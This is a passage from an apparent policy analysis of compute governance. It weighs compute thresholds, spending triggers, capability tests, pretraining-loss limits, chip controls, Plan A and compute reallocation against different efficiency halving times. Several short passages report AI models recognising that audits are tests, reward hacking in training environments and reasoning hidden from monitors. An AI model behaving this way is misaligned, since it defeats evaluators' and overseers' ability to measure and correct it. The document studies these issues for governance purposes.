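Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should trigger closer scrutiny, such as testing and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safety measures the developer must take. They also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. On this view, a false alarm does little damage because a harmless model only has to go through an assessment.

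Missing a capable model is the more serious error. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A capable model below the compute threshold generates none of that evidence, including any that would show regulators the threshold is in the wrong place.

Compute has also become a weaker guide to ability for reasons other than efficiency. Epoch AI notes that when the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of total compute, and more compute reliably meant a more capable model. Developers now also use compute to generate synthetic data, distil large models into small ones and train models to reason. Regulators often don't count these uses, so a developer's total can depend on the accounting rules.

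In principle, legislators can update an outdated threshold. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to meet objections, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

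### Alternative triggers

| Trigger | Does it track a fixed ability? | Where the halving time still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered on a schedule | Only if the cuts match H | The size of each cut |
| Developer's total spending | No | How soon small spenders gain the ability |
| Capability tests | Yes, if the tests are good | How many developers need testing |
| Pretraining loss | Partly | How far ability jumps if the limit is lifted |

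#### Lowering the number on a schedule

Suppose legislators assume a halving time of 8 months and write scheduled cuts to the threshold into law. After three years the threshold will have fallen 23-fold, to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the true halving time was 14 months, the threshold will be about a quarter of what it needed to be. If it was 5 months, the threshold will be about six times too high, and if it was 2 months, more than 10,000 times too high.

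Remeasuring efficiency each year would prevent such errors from building up. Just before each revision, the threshold could still be 5 times too high if the halving time is 5 months, and 64 times too high if it is 2 months. Annual revision is therefore good enough for most of the range but too slow for the fastest case.

#### Total spending

Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. It covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Anthropic now spends about $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure.

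A spending rule identifies the largest developers at any halving time. It also counts experiments and synthetic data, where Kaplan expects much of the compute to go, and a company can't escape it by training smaller models. But it doesn't track how capable a company's models are. If a model costs $100 million to train today and the halving time is 8 months, a developer could match it for $10 million in 27 months, even if chips got no cheaper. A company with no other spending that counts would then be well below Michigan's yearly limit.

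#### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do barely depend on the halving time, because a dangerous ability counts the same however little compute it took. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and tests limited to public models would come even later. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

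The tests are becoming less dependable. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's audits, Fable 5.2 showed more signs of this than the other recent Claude models.

If a law requires testing only for models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, the halving time determines how quickly developers can train capable models below that threshold without testing them. Requiring every developer to test would prevent this but cost far more.

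#### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a limit based on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after the first stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits, using loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, measured on OpenAI's own code, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

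OpenAI may be months from that range. Its unreleased November model reached 0.732, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the figure has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. If that continues, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the pre-2026 rate, the same progress would have taken roughly one and a half to two and a half years.

A loss limit doesn't loosen as pretraining becomes more efficient, because a model that reaches the limit with half the compute has still reached it. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

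Kaplan considers loss a useful research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. His clearest evidence is that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A given drop in loss also does not always bring the same gain in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss had recently been falling faster without a comparable acceleration in capability scores.

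Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no commercial harm, for example by changing how they finish pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, but a developer who weakened a model's final abilities would lose business. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity. They think auditors would notice such a blatant change, but might struggle to say whether a subtler one was cheating.

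Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores by any means, and Anthropic has thousands of training environments where this could happen. In its automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was lower in the largest model (2.67) than in the smallest (3.19). Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to identify the audit as a test. He accepts that better pretraining may let models do more reasoning where monitors can't see it, which is one of OpenAI's main worries.

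The halving time matters again when a loss limit ends. Researchers can keep finding better methods while the limit prevents anyone from using them in a full pretraining run. If research continues at its old pace, a one-year limit leaves an unused efficiency gain of 1.5-fold at a halving time of 22 months and 64-fold at 2 months. A developer could use the whole gain as soon as the limit was lifted, or a competitor could steal the methods first. Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gives more time for safety work, but they would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

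### Verdict

The conclusion that a fixed FLOP threshold will stop covering models of a given ability is **robust** because it holds at all five halving times. The date when this happens is **not robust**, because it depends on the halving time. If lawmakers leave one order of magnitude of margin, the threshold will need revising within five years at halving times of 14 months or less, but not at 22 months.

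The claim that a 10^26 threshold will keep covering the largest developers is **conditionally robust**. At the chip prices assumed above, a company that spends $14 billion a year on compute crosses the threshold if it puts at least 1% of that into a single model. The claim holds at every halving time as long as the largest developers spend at least that much on a single model, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they may not always need to.

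## Control over AI compute as a lasting policy lever

Besides setting training-compute thresholds, governments can restrict chip sales, inspect data centres or limit how much compute companies use for research. Chips are much easier to control than training methods, because only a few factories can make advanced chips, while anyone who learns of a better method can copy it. But each efficiency gain reduces the number of chips a developer needs, and enough of these gains could make the controls useless.

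People who say compute governance will last may mean that the developers with the most compute will stay ahead, that limits on compute will slow the most advanced AI, or that limits will keep a dangerous ability away from anyone the controls don't cover. The halving time affects these three claims differently.

### Whether the largest developers stay ahead

Falling costs seem to favour small developers. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips got cheaper and methods improved. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given quality, and the performance effect is that any given budget buys a better model.

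The paper illustrates the two effects with a large AI company, a mid-sized company and an individual, all with fixed budgets and the same methods. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a particular new ability. As training becomes more efficient, the large company can train one first, then the mid-sized company, and finally the individual. By then the large company has models with newer abilities that the other two can't yet afford to train.

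This order is the same at any halving time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If efficiency doubles for both countries, the ratio of their effective compute is still nine to one. The halving time only affects how long China takes to match what the US can do today. If China's compute doesn't grow, it needs 3.2 halvings, which take almost six years at a halving time of 22 months and about six months at a halving time of 2 months. If its compute grows fourfold a year, those times fall to 15 months and 5 months.

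The largest developers' lead could also widen. Pilz and colleagues note that these developers have increased their spending faster than others, design some of their own chips and publish less about their methods than they used to. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that efficiency gains give AI companies a reason to buy more compute.

A smaller developer can also erase the lead if it has better secret methods. With one-ninth of the compute, it would need methods nine times as efficient to match the larger one. That is possible, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same result. If the compute needed halves every 2 months, a ninefold advantage is only about six months of unpublished progress. If it halves every 22 months, the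 same advantage is nearly six years of progress, which would be very hard to keep secret.

The lead also shrinks if there is a ceiling on useful ability. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute would gain almost nothing. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, everyone else can catch up. The leader may still keep its customers, for example because its AI is built into software they already use, and in trading or litigation even a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

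Having the most capable model doesn't necessarily protect against misuse of weaker ones. A company with the best model might find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this kind of defense works in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

### Whether limits slow the most advanced AI

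Suppose compute for the largest training runs has been growing fourfold a year and governments freeze it. All further progress then has to come from efficiency gains. If those continue at the same rate, progress slows to 21% of its former pace if the compute needed for a given capability halves every 22 months, and to 75% if it halves every 2 months.

The freeze would slow progress further if researchers also needed large amounts of compute to find better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI examined how much compute researchers had used for past discoveries. He identified 36 innovations in the first stage of training for two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

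Many of the innovations took surprisingly little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and didn't require training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, because a method for splitting work across thousands of chips is hard to test on only a few.

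Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under various compute limits. About half fit within the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half fit within a limit of eight H100s, an Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

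The study could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each innovation and most of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models. It also leaves out the later stages of training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some of the innovations that used more compute than a limit would allow might have been possible anyway.

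Innovations also differ in how much they contribute to the efficiency gain, so half of them need not account for half of it. From their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. A small lab could have invented the Transformer under a strict cap, but it couldn't have used it in the large training runs where it saves the most compute.

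Research has also become more compute-intensive. Excluding the nine innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will require 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have had little effect on the research behind Llama 3 could therefore be a serious obstacle by then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also warns that scarcer compute may make it harder to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

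The table adds a rough case in which the freeze also halves the rate of efficiency gains.

| Halving time H (months) | Progress if efficiency gains continue | Progress if efficiency gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21% | 11% |
| 14 | 30% | 15% |
| 8 | 43% | 21% |
| 5 | 55% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |

The effect would be even larger in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where efficiency gains fade if the supply of experiments stops growing. In every case, progress is slower than without the freeze.

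All these figures apply only if the limit restricts developers. A cap on individual training runs might not restrict them, since, according to Kaplan, most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A limit that also covered experiments and synthetic data would be much harder to avoid.

### How long limits keep an ability out of reach

Suppose governments monitor every large data centre but can't track small groups of chips. A dangerous ability is out of reach for unmonitored developers until efficiency gains bring the compute it needs down to what they have. The time this takes is the protection window:

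protection window = log₂(compute needed now / compute outside control) × H

If the ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a thousandfold margin means the largest unmonitored group of chips can supply 10^23 FLOP. Eight H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could supply that much in about a year. A thousandfold reduction takes almost exactly ten halvings, so the window is about ten times the halving time.

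The table gives the window in years, first for this example and then with one change at a time.

| Halving time H (months) | Thousandfold margin | A tenth as much compute outside control | Efficiency improves half as fast | Compute outside control grows 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 18 | 24 | 37 | 11 |
| 14 | 12 | 16 | 23 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
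| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Finding and securing nine-tenths of the unmonitored chips makes the window only a third longer. Halving the speed of efficiency gains doubles the window, but governments know much more about inspecting buildings than about slowing research. The last column shows what happens if unmonitored developers keep spending the same amount while chips improve at the 1.3-fold annual rate that Barnett cites. Chip improvement matters most at long halving times, when it provides a large share of these developers' progress.

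A ten-year window requires a 44-fold margin at a halving time of 22 months and a 33,000-fold margin at 8 months. At 2 months, the margin would have to be about 10^18-fold, which no inspection system could achieve.

The relevant halving time is for catch-up progress, because somebody has already built the dangerous model. Scher's estimates for catching up, 2 to 3 months, are at the fast end of the range. But some of that speed may come from training on the output of better models, which isn't possible if those models are kept secret. Outsiders with few chips also benefit less from methods that save more compute in larger runs. For an isolated group with little hardware, a halving time of 8 or 14 months may therefore be more realistic than 2.

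Slowing the leading developers can also slow other developers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

The window applies only to developers who have to train the model themselves. Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads one that its developer has released, needs far less compute, and even a long halving time would not prevent either.

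### Plan A

The most detailed proposal to rely on compute controls is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

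Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, neither country has to trust the other, because they would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that both can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a country using the other 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode about the plan, report that the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

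It is uncertain how many chips could stay hidden. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post on the project's open questions, estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that both countries carry out their side competently.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would take as much compute as all the world's AI chips could supply when the deal begins. If 0.1% of the chips are hidden, the margin is a thousandfold and the windows are those in the table's second column. If 1.5% are hidden, the margin is only 67-fold, and the window is 11 years at a halving time of 22 months, 4 years at 8 months and 1 year at 2 months. For the plan to last a decade with 1.5% hidden, the halving time must be at least 20 months. If the halving time was 8 months before the deal, efficiency gains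 would have to slow to 40% of their earlier rate. If it was 2 months, they would have to slow to 10%.

The AI Futures Project does intend for participating countries to limit algorithmic progress and improve AI mainly by using more compute, because better methods, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. Its estimate of more than a decade also comes from a fuller model than this formula. The comparison still shows how much depends on slowing research, but the project doesn't propose to stop researchers from publishing.

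A critic in an online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* considers it a fatal gap that someone might publish a learning method efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on giant data centres useless. The critic wants security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. One of the plan's authors replied that this would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't protect the two governments from each other, because if both had the method, either could secretly use it.

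Tom Davidson objects that the plan would build up "dry tinder", because the world would keep making chips while the rules kept most of them away from research on more capable AI. If the deal collapsed, developers could redirect a huge amount of compute to that research at once. One alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve as fast as they can with the remaining chips. A participant in the same online discussion thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. With a thousandfold margin, a delay that long would require a halving time of 18 to 36 months, so the chip shortage would have to slow research a great deal unless efficiency gains are already at the slow end of the range.

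### Compute reallocation

Plan A would take years to negotiate. As a bridge to it, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move compute from research on more capable AI to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they don't think would be enough without a stronger agreement to follow.

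Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces the compute available for capabilities by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute keeps growing fourfold a year and efficiency gains continue unchanged, the company makes up for the cut in 10 months if the compute needed for a given capability halves every 22 months, in 7 months if it halves every 8 months, and in 3 months if it halves every 2 months. The cap would also leave less compute for finding better methods, so a one-year delay is plausible for much of this range. At the shortest halving time, about three-quarters of that delay would have to come from slower research.

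Auditing would be difficult because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Under the proposal, any work that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic auditing method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying to cheat.

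#### Unused methods and idle chips

Most ways of slowing AI leave developers with something they could use to speed up again. Larsen and colleagues compare three cases. If developers stop large training runs but continue research, they accumulate unused methods. If they move compute away from research, they can move it back. If they have to wait before using new models, they accumulate models more capable than the ones in use.

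The halving time determines how quickly unused methods accumulate. If research continued at its old pace during a five-year halt to larger training runs, developers would end up with these unused gains:

| Halving time H (months) | Unused efficiency gain after five years |
|---|---|
| 22 | 6.6-fold |
| 14 | 20-fold |
| 8 | 180-fold |
| 5 | 4,100-fold |
| 2 | 1 billion-fold |

The last row is more a warning about extrapolation than a forecast, because efficiency would almost certainly reach some limit first. Still, at a halving time of 8 months, a developer who resumed training with the same chips would immediately have 180 times as much effective compute. A secret project with the same methods would need 1/180 as much compute for a given result, even before the halt ended.

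AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the question of whether a developer that resumed training would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. The pause would still have some value even if the developer caught up completely. Larsen and colleagues argue that the build-up does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained for safety work and institutions. Governments could also lift the limits gradually or never lift them.

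*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a compute cap starts the slowdown immediately, while a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research has more lasting benefits. Elifland and romeo slightly favour the cap but think the two would work best together.

### The argument over Anthropic's figures

A day after Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN, a user of the online forum LessWrong, asked whether it had undermined plans of this kind. The user reasoned that Plan A can safely make research public only if governments monitor every data centre large enough to use it. If leading models take no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous one, or might be already. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, thought that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause couldn't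 last as long.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Even if matching Fable 5 now takes only 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, as Nesov guesses, matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Three people posted the informal comments in this exchange within hours.

If an ability takes a third as much compute as planners assumed, the protection window shortens by 1.6 halving times. That is almost three years if compute requirements halve every 22 months, 13 months if they halve every 8 months, and 3 months if they halve every 2 months. The window still wouldn't close for small unmonitored groups, because eight H100s would need about a thousand years to perform 10^26 operations.

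For a secret government project, however, the median estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the other side detects it. At the rate assumed above, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two days and 3 × 10^26 in less than a week. Plan A could therefore not have kept a model like Fable 5 away from a project of that size. The plan depends on superintelligence requiring far more compute than the roughly 2 × 10^28 FLOP that those chips could supply in a year, and Anthropic's disclosure provides little evidence about whether it does.

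### Verdict

The claim that developers with the most compute will stay ahead is **conditionally robust**, but the length of their lead is **not robust**. The claim holds at all five halving times if everyone can use the same methods and more capable AI continues to be more useful. With nine times its rival's compute, the leader can stay ahead even with worse methods, as long as the rival's methods are less than nine times as efficient.

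The claim that compute limits slow the most advanced AI is **robust** if the limits reduce the total compute developers use to improve their models, but the size of the slowdown is **not robust**. Freezing training compute removes 79% of progress at a halving time of 22 months, but only 25% at 2 months if research continues as before.

The claim that limits on compute will keep a given ability out of others' reach for ten years is **not robust**. With a thousandfold margin, it holds at halving times of 14 and 22 months but fails at 8 months or less. The claim that limits will work for eighteen months is **conditionally robust**. It holds at all five halving times if the margin is at least a thousandfold and the compute outside control grows no faster than 1.3-fold a year. The claim that limits will work permanently fails at all five halving times unless efficiency gains eventually stop.
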